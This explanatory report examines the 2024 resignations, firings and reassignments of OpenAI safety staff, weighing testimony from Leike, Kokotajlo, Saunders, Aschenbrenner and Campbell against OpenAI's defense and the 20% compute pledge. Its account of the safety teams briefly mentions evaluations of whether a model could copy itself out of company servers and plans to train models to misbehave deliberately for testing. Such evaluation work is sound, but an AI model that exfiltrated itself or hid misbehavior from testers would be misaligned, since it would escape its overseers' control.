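# The 2024 departures of OpenAI safety staff and whether they show that safety lost priority

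## OpenAI's safety teams and the people who left them in 2024

OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically valuable work. In 2019 OpenAI restructured so it could raise money from investors, but left the nonprofit's board in charge. It employed people to study how AGI could go wrong. During 2024 many of them resigned, and OpenAI fired or reassigned others. Critics took this as evidence that the company had put products ahead of safety. OpenAI and some of those who left gave other explanations.

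The argument is mostly about AGI safety staff, who worked on the long-term dangers of very capable AI. Other OpenAI employees worked on moderation and reliability for products already in use, and the company could cut back one kind of work while expanding the other.

### The four teams

At the end of 2023, OpenAI had three technical safety teams. According to The Decoder, Safety Systems worked on current models, Preparedness on the most advanced models under development, and Superalignment on the much smarter systems that might come later. A policy group, later called AGI Readiness, gave advice.

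Of OpenAI's safety teams, Superalignment looked furthest ahead, to AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI announced the team on July 5, 2023, under Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and then chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment (the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend). OpenAI trains its chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, but people cannot reliably rate the work of a system much smarter than they are. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Leike and Sutskever proposed to build an automated researcher about as capable as a human one, then use large amounts of computing power to scale up its work on aligning stronger systems. They planned to develop AI tools to help people judge answers they couldn't judge alone, and to automate the search for problems in a model's behavior and internal workings. They also planned to deliberately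 train some models to misbehave, to test whether their methods caught it. They gave themselves four years. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power, or "compute", that it had already secured.

The daily work was more ordinary than the goal. William Saunders, who joined the alignment team in 2021, worked on getting language models to spot mistakes in other language models' output. He later managed four people who studied what happens inside a model as it processes text, and the group released a free tool for this research.

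Preparedness dealt with dangers that might arrive sooner. When OpenAI launched the team in October 2023, under the MIT professor Aleksander Madry, it asked how dangerous its most advanced systems would be if misused and what a thief could do with a stolen model. In a text for that autumn's AI Safety Summit in Britain, OpenAI assigned alignment to Superalignment and the growing risk of misuse to Preparedness. But Preparedness also tested whether a model could act on its own, for instance by copying itself out of the company's servers. Madry told a US Senate forum that the team wanted to take the discussion of catastrophe "beyond hypothetical scenarios to measurements" (*Statement of Aleksander Mądry*, 2023).

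Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, the team would score each model, with and without safeguards, as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. In cybersecurity, for example, a model would rate "high" if it could find and exploit valuable weaknesses in well-defended targets without human help. OpenAI committed not to release any model that scored above medium with safeguards in place, and to stop developing any that still scored critical.

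Safety Systems was larger and closer to the product. OpenAI's job advertisement *Software Engineer, AI Safety* describes the team's purpose as making models safe, robust and reliable in real-world use. This work has an obvious business case, because customers do not want a chatbot that insults them or provides malware, so the team's growth is weak evidence about the fate of longer-term research. The two kinds of work are not wholly separate, though. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) points out that some of the most effective ways of controlling today's models came from researchers whose main concern was AGI.

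The AGI Readiness group, led by the policy researcher Miles Brundage, studied whether OpenAI and the world could cope with AGI if the company built it. His definition of readiness, quoted in Obsolete's *End of an Era*, covered safely developing and deploying increasingly capable systems, and also governing them. The group advised executives and the board, and it included a team of economists until shortly before its end. Rosie Campbell, who belonged to AGI Readiness, later testified at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the group worried especially about a few companies coming to control a disproportionate share of AI capability (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

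OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, ten months into a planned four-year effort, and its AGI Readiness team in October. Some of AGI Readiness's projects went to a new Mission Alignment team, which OpenAI also later disbanded, according to CTech. OpenAI kept Preparedness and Safety Systems longer but reorganized them. By December 2025, the head of preparedness was a post within Safety Systems, according to a job listing cited by SiliconANGLE (2025). TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July 2026 and assigned its subject areas to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team but did not dispute that separate leaders now handle biological, cyber and other risks. TNW also reported that OpenAI put its safety and research teams under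 a single leader that summer.

### The board crisis of November 2023

On November 17, 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. OpenAI (2023) announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter calling for his return, and he was back within five days. Sutskever and two independent directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, lost or gave up their board seats. The failed dismissal was the turning point for some safety staff, because only the board could overrule the chief executive. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who already had doubts about the company, told Goldman that it "sealed the deal". Campbell testified that the new directors lacked the safety experience of the old ones.

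### Who left, and when

Jan Leike resigned in May 2024, within hours of Sutskever, and later joined the rival AI company Anthropic. Miles Brundage announced on October 23, 2024, that he was resigning and that OpenAI was disbanding its AGI Readiness team. The table lists seven other departures by date.

| Date in 2024 | Name | Job at OpenAI | Kind of exit | Destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 15 | William Saunders | Manager on Superalignment | Resigned | Later METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models; has since left |
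| April | Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance researcher | Resigned | Founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit |
| April | Leopold Aschenbrenner | Researcher on Superalignment | Fired | Founded an investment firm |
| July | Aleksander Madry | Head of Preparedness | Moved | AI reasoning research, still at OpenAI |
| August | John Schulman | Cofounder and researcher | Resigned | Anthropic |
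| November 15 | Lilian Weng | Vice president of research and safety; earlier head of Safety Systems | Resigned | Cofounded Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company |
| Late 2024 | Rosie Campbell | Policy researcher on AGI Readiness | Resigned | None announced on leaving |

Others who left that year include Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, and Collin Burns and Jeffrey Wu, both of whom Goldman counts among the departed AGI safety researchers.

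This list covers several kinds of event. OpenAI reportedly fired Aschenbrenner for leaking information (Hetzner, 2024, *OpenAI’s leadership shakeup continues*). Madry never left the company. Weng ran the team with the closest ties to the product, and *OpenAI Loses Key Safety Researcher Lilian Weng Amid Leadership Changes* quotes her farewell post, which expressed "extremely high confidence" in the team's future. WIRED later reported that other OpenAI researchers joined her in founding a new company.

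The best-known estimate of how many people left comes from Kokotajlo, who told Goldman in August 2024 that only about 16 of about 30 people working on AGI safety remained. Goldman's headline described this 47% loss as "nearly half", and Obsolete later reported it as "more than half". Kokotajlo's estimate was informed, since he had worked at OpenAI until April and still had friends there, but it depends on who counts as AGI safety staff. He also said that some former Superalignment researchers had moved to other OpenAI teams, where they could work on similar projects.

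News that OpenAI had dissolved Superalignment came on May 17 (Fortune, 2024). Saunders had left three months earlier, and Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner about a month earlier, so the dissolution cannot have caused their departures. Conditions inside the company before May could have, as could individual circumstances. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Staffers Responsible for Safety Are Jumping Ship* found none of the three, nor Leike, on an early copy of the November letter backing Altman. This is a faint sign of earlier estrangement, but that copy had 702 names and the final version had more, so they may have signed late.

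With Campbell the sequence runs the other way. OpenAI broke up AGI Readiness first, offered its members the chance to find other jobs in the company, and Campbell then left. (The Mendocino Voice's account of the testimony also puts the end of Superalignment in late 2024, which is about half a year too late.)

### Three claims inside "deprioritization"

The accusation that OpenAI "deprioritized" safety can mean that safety work lost resources, that it lost authority over launches, or that the people doing it lost the freedom to publish and dissent. Any of these could happen without the others, since a company could double its safety budget and still ignore the results.

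Resources are the easiest to check in principle, since compute and staff can be counted. The natural test is OpenAI's pledge of 20% of the compute it had secured by mid-2023. Six people familiar with Superalignment's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received anything close to that. Their account is good evidence that compute fell short, though it is anonymous and leaves open how much the company had promised for any given year. One of the six said nobody ever told the team whether the pledge meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or very little until the end. If OpenAI's total compute grew tenfold after mid-2023, the entire pledge would equal only 2% of the new total. Internal allocation records would settle much of this. Obsolete put OpenAI's headcount at about 1,700 in October 2024, up by nearly 1,000 in a year, so a safety team could have kept every member and still shrunk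 as a share of the company. The closing of a team, taken alone, proves little about resources, because its members may continue the same work elsewhere in the company with the same compute.

On paper, OpenAI's safety staff never had the authority to stop a release. Under the 2023 framework, the Preparedness team reported its findings to a Safety Advisory Group drawn from across the company, the group made a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate decided. The board could reverse the decision. OpenAI said leadership could also act without the group, which had no power to "filibuster". When OpenAI updated the framework in 2025, the group still only made recommendations. A claim that safety staff lost authority therefore has to rest on what happened in practice, such as launches that went ahead against their advice, tests cut short to meet a date, or a board less willing to step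 in than the one that dismissed Altman. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, cites unnamed sources who said staff had nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. That schedule is a sign of pressure, but to show that staff lost authority, one would also need to know whether the testers asked for more time and who refused them.

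The useful evidence on freedom to publish and dissent would be successive versions of the company's publication rules, papers it held back or made authors soften, and records of what happened to employees who objected to a decision. Most of the public evidence is testimony. Kokotajlo told Goldman that there was a "chilling effect" on research about AGI risk and that the communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what researchers could publish. Brundage, who had helped write several versions of the rules, thought some limits were reasonable in industry but had come to find the company's too tight for his own work. He also told colleagues in his farewell note, which Obsolete reproduced, that people usually overestimate the downsides of raising concerns.

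Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit contracts put departing employees' earned equity at risk unless they promised not to criticize the company. A former employee's silence about compute or launches in that period is therefore weak evidence that there was nothing to report.

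## The view that the departures show safety losing priority

The critics' case depends on the departing staff who spoke. They held different jobs and left months apart, but they all said OpenAI habitually made commitments about safety and then put other things first. Jan Leike, the most senior of them, wrote when he resigned in May 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as Goldman reported. As co-head of Superalignment, he knew what the team had asked for and what it got.

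The writer Gary Marcus, in *Scoop*, described similar complaints made in private. In the summer of 2024 he talked with three people who had left OpenAI since the board crisis, and all three told him that the company had broken promises and that they had lost faith in Altman and in OpenAI's commitment to safety. One of them was William Saunders, who had also spoken publicly, so Marcus's account adds at most two new witnesses.

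### Kokotajlo on reviews that stopped nothing

Daniel Kokotajlo's job was to forecast AI progress. Before he joined OpenAI in 2022, he predicted that AGI might arrive in 2050. By June 2024 he gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2027, according to a New York Times article that the NZ Herald reprinted. He also put the chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70%.

Kokotajlo said he urged Altman in 2023 to "pivot to safety", by putting more of OpenAI's effort into reducing the dangers of AI and less into racing to improve its models. He said Altman claimed to agree, but not much changed. Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024, writing to his team that he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly" as its systems approached human-level intelligence. He also refused to sign the company's exit agreement.

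Kokotajlo's most specific complaint was about the deployment safety board, a joint body of OpenAI and Microsoft that was supposed to review new models for major risks before release. He said that Microsoft began testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained the unreleased GPT-4. Colleagues told him that Microsoft had not obtained the board's approval. He said the board did nothing to stop a wider release when it found out.

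Microsoft denied this at the time, saying the Indian tests had used no OpenAI models. After a New Yorker investigation reported the episode, Microsoft confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 in India, according to the Indian news site Madhyamam. Kokotajlo was therefore right about the central fact, although he had it secondhand. Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, gave a matching account to a Senate subcommittee in September 2024, testifying that Microsoft had launched the model to tens of thousands of users without approval (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2024).

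The episode is good evidence that the reviewers had little authority over launches, but weaker evidence that they had lost authority. Microsoft bypassed the review, reportedly against OpenAI's advice, and did so before OpenAI had set up Superalignment or Preparedness. The first formal review process seems to have been weak from the start.

Kokotajlo had more direct knowledge of the freedom to publish, because a governance researcher writes about the subjects that a company's communications staff would want to check. But when he described a "chilling effect" on risk research to Goldman, he gave no example of a paper that OpenAI had blocked or softened. He also said that people focused on AGI safety were "being increasingly marginalized". He was speaking in August 2024, four months after he left, and he acknowledged that he could not see what went on behind the scenes among the company's leaders.

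He told Goldman that in 2022 the plan at OpenAI and across the industry was to evaluate the long-term risks of AGI and get companies to commit to responses when a model crossed a dangerous threshold. Those commitments would then serve as a template for legislation. He called OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the most powerful models, "in some sense" a betrayal of that plan. However, lobbying against a bill is different from cutting a safety team.

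OpenAI answered the New York Times in June and Goldman in August with nearly the same statement. The company said it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial.

This looks more alarming the sooner one expects AGI, because a company with three years to prepare cannot put off some safety problems that a company with twenty years could leave for later. Toner made this point when Senator Josh Hawley asked her whether OpenAI was doing enough to vet its products and protect the public. She replied that she had "serious concerns" if the company's most aggressive predictions about its own progress were correct, and was somewhat less worried if they were wrong.

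### Saunders on deadlines, security and resources

Saunders was a manager on OpenAI's Superalignment team until February 2024 and gave no reasons when he left. That summer he said in a podcast interview, quoted by Windows Central, that he had not wanted to end up working for "the Titanic of AI". He told Marcus that he doubted the company would honor its safety commitments once its models became dangerous, though he was not worried about any particular product it was about to release. He also objected that a chief executive could release a dangerous model even if everyone else opposed it.

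*Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), from the same Senate hearing as Toner's testimony, contains more concrete allegations. Saunders said that for long periods, vulnerabilities at OpenAI would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass access controls and steal the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4. He credited OpenAI with pioneering some tests for dangerous capabilities, but said it had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor". He also said that Superalignment's leaders and many of its key researchers had resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed".

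He told Senator Richard Blumenthal under oath that this happened because OpenAI would tell customers a product would ship by a certain date and only then decide how much safety work to do. Office politics affected that decision. On security, he said, OpenAI was reluctant to adopt safer systems if they made extra work for researchers or slowed them down, because of a goal the company called "research velocity".

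This supports the claim about authority better than anything Kokotajlo said, because it describes a routine and not a single incident. If the launch date comes first, safety staff can do only the testing that fits, whatever the written rules allow them to recommend. But Saunders didn't name a launch where this happened. He researched how models process text, so he probably knew about release testing mostly through the colleagues who did it. He had also left before OpenAI released GPT-4o in May. Toner told the senators that staff had raised concerns about whether OpenAI could fully carry out its safety commitments before that launch, which came a day before a Google event. She had left the board six months before the launch.

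Toner was careful about how much she alleged. Hawley read her Altman's statement to the Senate that OpenAI tests extensively, brings in outside experts and builds in safeguards before releasing any new system, and asked her if it was accurate. She said the company's activities could be described that way, but the important questions were how much testing was enough and who decided.

Saunders was in a better position to judge resources because he managed people on the team that was short of them. Six anonymous sources had complained to Fortune about Superalignment's compute, and Saunders made the same complaint under his own name in his testimony. He gave no figures, so his testimony doesn't show how large the shortfall was.

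### Aschenbrenner's memo and his firing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another member of Superalignment, is the only main witness whom OpenAI fired. Woo and Palazzolo of The Information first reported that the company had dismissed him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Their source did not make clear what information was involved.

Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024 that he had written an internal memo in 2023 calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing its models or key research secrets. He showed it to some colleagues and a couple of company leaders, most of whom called it helpful. By his account, OpenAI had a major security incident a few weeks later, and he sent the memo to two or so board members. The board apparently pressed management about security, and management was unhappy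 with him. He said the human resources department gave him a formal warning, and someone there told him that worrying about Chinese espionage was racist.

The alleged leak involved a different document, a brainstorming paper by Aschenbrenner on the safety and security measures that OpenAI would need on the way to AGI. He had shared it with three outside researchers for feedback. He said this was normal practice at the company and that he had first removed a reference to a future computing cluster. When he asked which part was confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He did not think this was sensitive, because the company had already published Superalignment's four-year deadline.

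The headline of Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* simplifies what he claimed. By his account, the company said it was firing him for the leak, and that it was not giving him a second warning because it had already warned him over the memo. It also accused him of not being forthcoming about whom he had shared the paper with, and objected to how he had discussed AI policy with outsiders. He said that before the firing, a company lawyer asked whether he and the Superalignment team were loyal to OpenAI, and what he had done during the board crisis. He had not signed the letter calling for Altman's return.

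OpenAI denies that he lost his job because of the memo. Its spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said that the company appreciated his concerns but that they had not led to his departure, according to *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star. The article revealed that in early 2023 a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system and taken details from employees' discussions about its technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where the company builds its models. OpenAI's executives told staff about the breach in April 2023 but did not disclose it publicly, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also did not inform the FBI. They took the hacker for a private person, knew of no ties to any foreign state, and so did not think the breach endangered national security.

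The two sides also disagree about when the incident happened. In a fuller version of the statement, carried by CryptoSlate, Bourgeois said that OpenAI had dealt with this incident and informed its board before Aschenbrenner joined the company. Aschenbrenner said the incident came a few weeks after he wrote his memo, when he was already an employee. Both statements can be true only if they refer to different incidents. The internal warning and the notes of the dismissal meeting would show whether the memo counted against him.

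Aschenbrenner acknowledged that he had not always been diplomatic, that he had probably annoyed people, and that OpenAI had no obligation to keep someone who disagreed with its direction. Even so, his account is the most direct evidence that employees faced consequences for dissenting about safety. Management could reasonably object to an employee sharing company plans with outsiders, but a warning for sending a security memo to the board, which was legally in charge of OpenAI, is much harder to defend. If that part of his account is accurate, the warning matters whether or not the memo contributed to his firing.

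He told Patel that OpenAI had decided not to keep its promise to give Superalignment 20% of its compute. He was willing to debate how much compute the team should have had, but he objected to OpenAI breaking a promise it had made publicly and used to recruit people. He said the fixed share was meant to protect long-term research from whatever seemed more urgent at the time, because something more urgent always turned up. He also said leaders told him security was the top priority, then declined to spend serious money or accept trade-offs for it.

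Saunders's description of weak access controls fits this, although both men worked on the same team and may have formed their views together. OpenAI's head of security, Matt Knight, told the Times that the company had begun investing in security years before ChatGPT.

### The fall from 30 safety staff to 16

Critics often cite Kokotajlo's estimate to Goldman that only about 16 of some 30 AGI safety staff remained, because individual testimony can always come from a few unhappy people. But the estimate comes from one former employee, who decided whom to count. If he had used a broader definition that included 50 people, the same 14 departures would have been a loss of 28% instead of 47%. He also seems to have tracked only the original 30, so the estimate would leave out anyone OpenAI hired for similar work afterwards.

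If the estimate is right and each of the 30 people would ordinarily have a 20% chance of leaving within a year, independently of the others, six would leave on average. The probability that exactly *k* people leave is C(30, *k*) × 0.2^*k* × 0.8^(30−*k*), where C(30, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people out of 30. Adding this up for every *k* from 14 to 30 gives the chance that at least 14 leave, which is about 0.1%, or roughly one in 1,100. The table shows how the answer changes with the assumptions.

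| Each person's chance of leaving in a year | How people decide | Period | Chance of 14 or more exits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Independently | 12 months | 0.1% |
| One in three | Independently | 12 months | 9% |
| One in three | Independently | 8 months | 0.5% |
| 20% | In ten groups of three | 12 months | 3% |
| 20% | In six groups of five | 12 months | 10% |

If normal turnover is one in three rather than one in five, the loss is about a hundred times as likely. These rates are only illustrations. A useful comparison would be the share of OpenAI's other researchers, or of safety researchers at its rivals, who left over the same months. Kokotajlo, speaking in August, described an exodus "in 2024". If all 14 left within those eight months, the loss is harder to put down to chance than if they had left over a longer period.

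The weakest assumption in the calculation is that people leave independently. Colleagues who work closely together hear the same news, get offers from the same rivals, and may follow a manager they admire. The last two rows are a crude correction for this, in which people leave in whole groups or not at all. A large loss then takes only a few decisions to leave, so it happens by chance far more often. If several researchers quit because Leike did, their exits may still count against OpenAI, since Leike said he was leaving over its priorities, but they are closer to one piece of evidence than to several.

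Showing that the departures were not due to chance would not show what caused them. Kokotajlo thought people were "individually giving up", but he said he could not speak to everyone's reasons. Goldman's list of people who left includes John Schulman, who denied that he was leaving over a lack of support for alignment research.

### Campbell's testimony and the Musk trial

Elon Musk, who cofounded OpenAI and later started a rival company, xAI, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had abandoned its charitable mission in order to enrich insiders. On May 7, 2026, his lawyers called Rosie Campbell, formerly of the AGI Readiness team, to testify. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she said that during her years at OpenAI the company had come to focus less on research and more on commercial products. When OpenAI dissolved her team, she saw no other role there in which she could do the work she wanted,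 and she thought the company would struggle to achieve its mission without that work.

Campbell testified under oath two years after the main wave of departures and faced hostile questions. Her evidence is mainly about resources. If no other team at the company did the same work, closing AGI Readiness was more than a reorganization. But she was a policy researcher, so she was less able to judge how well the company's technical safety work was going.

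TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reported that OpenAI's lawyers got Campbell to concede that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's. This was awkward for Musk, who presented himself as the defender of OpenAI's original mission. But the comparison does little to answer the charge that safety lost priority, because a company can be more careful than a competitor but less careful than it used to be. The lawyers also asked whether developing AI required enormous computing power, of the kind OpenAI got from its deals with Microsoft. Campbell agreed that commercial products needed it but said the mission did not necessarily. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, Altman testified the following week that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money to develop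 safe and powerful AI.

In its coverage of the trial, TechCrunch described the India test as one of the red flags that led the board to dismiss Altman in 2023. Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who voted to dismiss him, said in a recorded deposition that the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Musk's lawyers also alleged that Altman had released another model, GPT-4 Turbo, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom they had hired as an expert on nonprofits, testified that no board should tolerate such conduct. He was assuming that the allegation was true, so his testimony is not evidence for it.

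The court never resolved these disputes. On May 18, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for bringing his claims, and it did not rule on their merits (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The outcome therefore neither supports nor undermines what Campbell and the former directors said about safety. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict the same day (OPB, 2026, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*). She said there was so much evidence that Musk had sued too late that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot" (Fortune, 2026). Musk vowed to appeal (PBS).

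## The view that the departures had other causes

The case that people left for other reasons rests mainly on John Schulman, Lilian Weng and Aleksander Madry, who all gave up senior safety posts at OpenAI in the second half of 2024 without publicly accusing the company of neglecting safety. Between them they had led alignment research, Safety Systems and Preparedness, so they were at least as well placed to judge OpenAI's priorities as Kokotajlo or Saunders.

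### Schulman's denial

Schulman announced in August 2024 that he was going to Anthropic to deepen his focus on alignment and return to hands-on technical work. "I'm not leaving due to lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI," he wrote in the same message, adding that company leaders had been "very committed to investing in this area" and that his decision was personal (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati’s startup*).

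This is the best single piece of evidence on OpenAI's side. Schulman cofounded the company and was due to take over Leike's role, according to The Decoder's *John Schulman, OpenAI co-founder and key ChatGPT developer, leaves for Anthropic*. He would have known what alignment researchers asked for and what they got. He could have thanked his colleagues without mentioning resources, but he chose to deny the specific charge Leike had made three months earlier. He did so as he left for a competitor, when he no longer needed to please his bosses. OpenAI's exit contracts may have affected how people wrote their farewells, but a promise not to criticize the company doesn't require anyone to praise it.

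Still, Schulman had been in line for Leike's job for only about three months, all after Leike had publicly embarrassed the company. Leike was describing the period before that. Both men could be right, since OpenAI's leaders could have kept Superalignment short of compute in the winter and treated alignment researchers better in the summer.

Although Schulman said OpenAI supported alignment research, he left to do that research at a rival, Anthropic, where he hoped to work "alongside people deeply engaged with the topics I'm most interested in". Leike was already there. Schulman evidently thought Anthropic was a better place for alignment research, at least for him. But a lab can become a worse place for this work because good colleagues have left, even while its leaders keep funding it.

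Schulman's next move weakens that reply. He left Anthropic after five months and in early 2025 joined the startup of Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, which did not yet have a public name or a clear product. Goldman could not find out why. If joining Anthropic was a judgment on safety at OpenAI, leaving so soon should count as a judgment on Anthropic, and there is no sign that it was. He was more likely looking for work that suited him, as he said.

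### Weng's farewell and Madry's transfer

In her November 2024 farewell post, Weng wrote that after almost seven years at OpenAI she was ready to reset and explore something new. She also wrote that Safety Systems had more than 80 scientists, researchers and policy experts. Superalignment had about 25 people left when OpenAI dissolved it, according to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). A company with more than 80 people on one safety team had not given up on safety in general, though Safety Systems dealt mainly with deployed models.

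In July 2026 Weng stepped down from Thinking Machines Lab, which she had cofounded with Murati, saying that stress and workload had made her ill. OpenAI confirmed the next day that she was rejoining, according to The Next Web's *She left the AI race over her health*. Her new subject is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. If she had left because she thought OpenAI was reckless, she probably would not have returned to work on one of the riskiest problems in the field. But she returned to a different job, and the company had changed a lot.

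Madry's case is harder to interpret because he said nothing. OpenAI moved him out of Preparedness in July 2024. Altman wrote on X that Madry was working on a "very important research project" and that two executives, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Weng, would take over the team "as part of unifying our safety work" (Kaur and Biswas, Reuters). A spokesperson said Madry would have a bigger role in the research organization. The Information, which first reported the move, described his new job as fundamental work on reasoning. It cited a person who had seen the internal announcement and thought the new job looked much less prominent.

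These accounts are compatible, because a research project can matter a lot to a company and still carry less authority than a post whose holder evaluates every major model for catastrophic risks. OpenAI also said that Madry would keep working on core AI safety, according to CNBC's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*. None of the reports established whether he had asked for the move. A former senior employee later said anonymously that Madry had at one point been the only person in a safety role with any real power. If so, the safety staff lost some authority when he was transferred, even if he was happy with the move.

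CNBC pointed out that OpenAI reassigned Madry less than a week before July 22, when five senators sent Altman a letter about safety. The timing made the move look worse, but the letter came later, so it cannot have caused the move.

### OpenAI's defense and the 20% pledge

OpenAI first defended itself in May, the day after Leike's resignation. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) reported that Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, posted a joint reply on X acknowledging that making a new technology safe for the first time was hard. They called for rigorous testing and "a very tight feedback loop". Kahn interpreted this as a shift toward testing the models under development and away from theoretical work on controlling much more powerful ones. A few days later, OpenAI (2024) wrote that safety work had always happened across the company.

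If Kahn is right, the quarrel was partly over method. Researchers can reasonably believe that they will learn more about future systems by studying existing ones. A company that acts on this belief has not necessarily stopped caring about the future, though the people whose work it sets aside lose their resources either way.

On May 28, the board formed a Safety and Security Committee to advise on critical safety decisions. Four directors, including Altman, led it. OpenAI (2024) also named five of its own experts as members, including Madry, Weng and Schulman. By mid-November, all three had left the posts that had qualified them for the committee.

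The committee became stronger. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices*, published in September 2024, it became an independent board committee chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Altman was not on the new list of members. Company leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations before major releases, and the committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until its concerns were addressed. It had already reviewed the safety assessment of OpenAI's o1 model.

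The committee's power to delay launches is the best evidence against the claim that safety lost authority over them. The board could already reverse a launch decision under the 2023 framework, but now four named directors had to review the evidence each time. However, safety staff gained no veto, and the committee depended on company leaders for its briefings. If the committee delayed a launch against the chief executive's wishes, that would show how effective its power was in practice.

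In a letter (US Senate, 2024), Senator Brian Schatz and four colleagues asked whether OpenAI would honor its commitment to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research. They also asked what steps it was taking and, if it would not honor the commitment, what the real percentage was. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on July 31 that the company would keep its promise, according to NDTV. He wrote that the company had always meant the commitment to cover safety efforts across OpenAI, not just one team. The next day, Altman also described the promise on X as at least 20% of computing resources for safety efforts "across the entire company".

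The July 2023 announcement partly supports this view. OpenAI promised to spend 20% of the compute it had secured by then on "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" over four years, and said it expected many teams to contribute. So the compute was never reserved for the Superalignment team alone, and in 2024 OpenAI still had three years to deliver it. But in the announcement, OpenAI treated the safety of current models like ChatGPT as separate, existing work. Altman's 2024 version of the promise didn't exclude this work, so OpenAI could count compute spent on making ChatGPT refuse dangerous requests, and could in principle meet the target without any research on superintelligence.

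The change matters because Superalignment's complaint was about research compute. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute in between. Kahn's sources said senior executives routinely turned down Superalignment's flex requests, even though the team was far below 20%. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. The company's later statements do not rebut this account, because OpenAI could have been spending heavily on safety elsewhere.

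Two more letters followed in August. In one, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan asked for every instance in which an OpenAI product had bypassed safety protocols, and for a flowchart showing who could veto a release and who could overrule them (US Senate, 2024). Full answers would be more useful than most of the testimony about authority. The other letter, from Senator Chuck Grassley, mainly concerned the company's non-disclosure agreements (US Senate, 2024).

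### Board politics, job offers and the date of AGI

Some staff might have left even if OpenAI had doubled its safety budget. Ilya Sutskever is the clearest example, because his position would have been difficult at any company whose chief executive he had helped to fire. He voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023, publicly regretted it, and never returned to work after Altman did. Fortune reported that when he formally left in May 2024, he wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe AGI.

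The board crisis may also explain some of Superalignment's trouble. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's compute problems got worse after it, and sources also said that only Sutskever had enough influence to get the team its share. On this account, the team ran short of compute because Sutskever had lost a power struggle, not because executives had decided that long-term safety mattered less. It would also mean that the company's long-term safety research depended on one man's standing with his colleagues. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start, in which case the crisis cannot be the main cause.

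Competing job offers are a more ordinary explanation. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) described a small group of researchers who move constantly between the leading labs. In one month, Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. Thinking Machines was affected more than most. Kahn and Goldman's *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (2026) reported that several key employees had left in a single week to return to OpenAI. The Next Web reported that 13 of the lab's 42 founding members had left by May 2026.

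That is a loss of 31% for a company less than two years old, with no comparable dispute over safety. It makes high ordinary turnover more believable, so the drop Kokotajlo counted, from about 30 safety staff to 16, is somewhat less striking. But the comparison is rough, because startups are unstable and Meta and OpenAI were offering huge pay packages in 2026.

Competing offers also explain some of the 2024 departures much better than others. Leike, Schulman and Weng went to rival labs or startups, while Kokotajlo founded a nonprofit and put his equity at risk, and Campbell announced no new job. Pay is only part of what attracts researchers. Axios found that they also care about access to compute and influence over what gets built, much the same things Superalignment's members said they lacked. A researcher who accepts a rival's offer of more compute leaves both because of the offer and because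 their own lab gave them too little.

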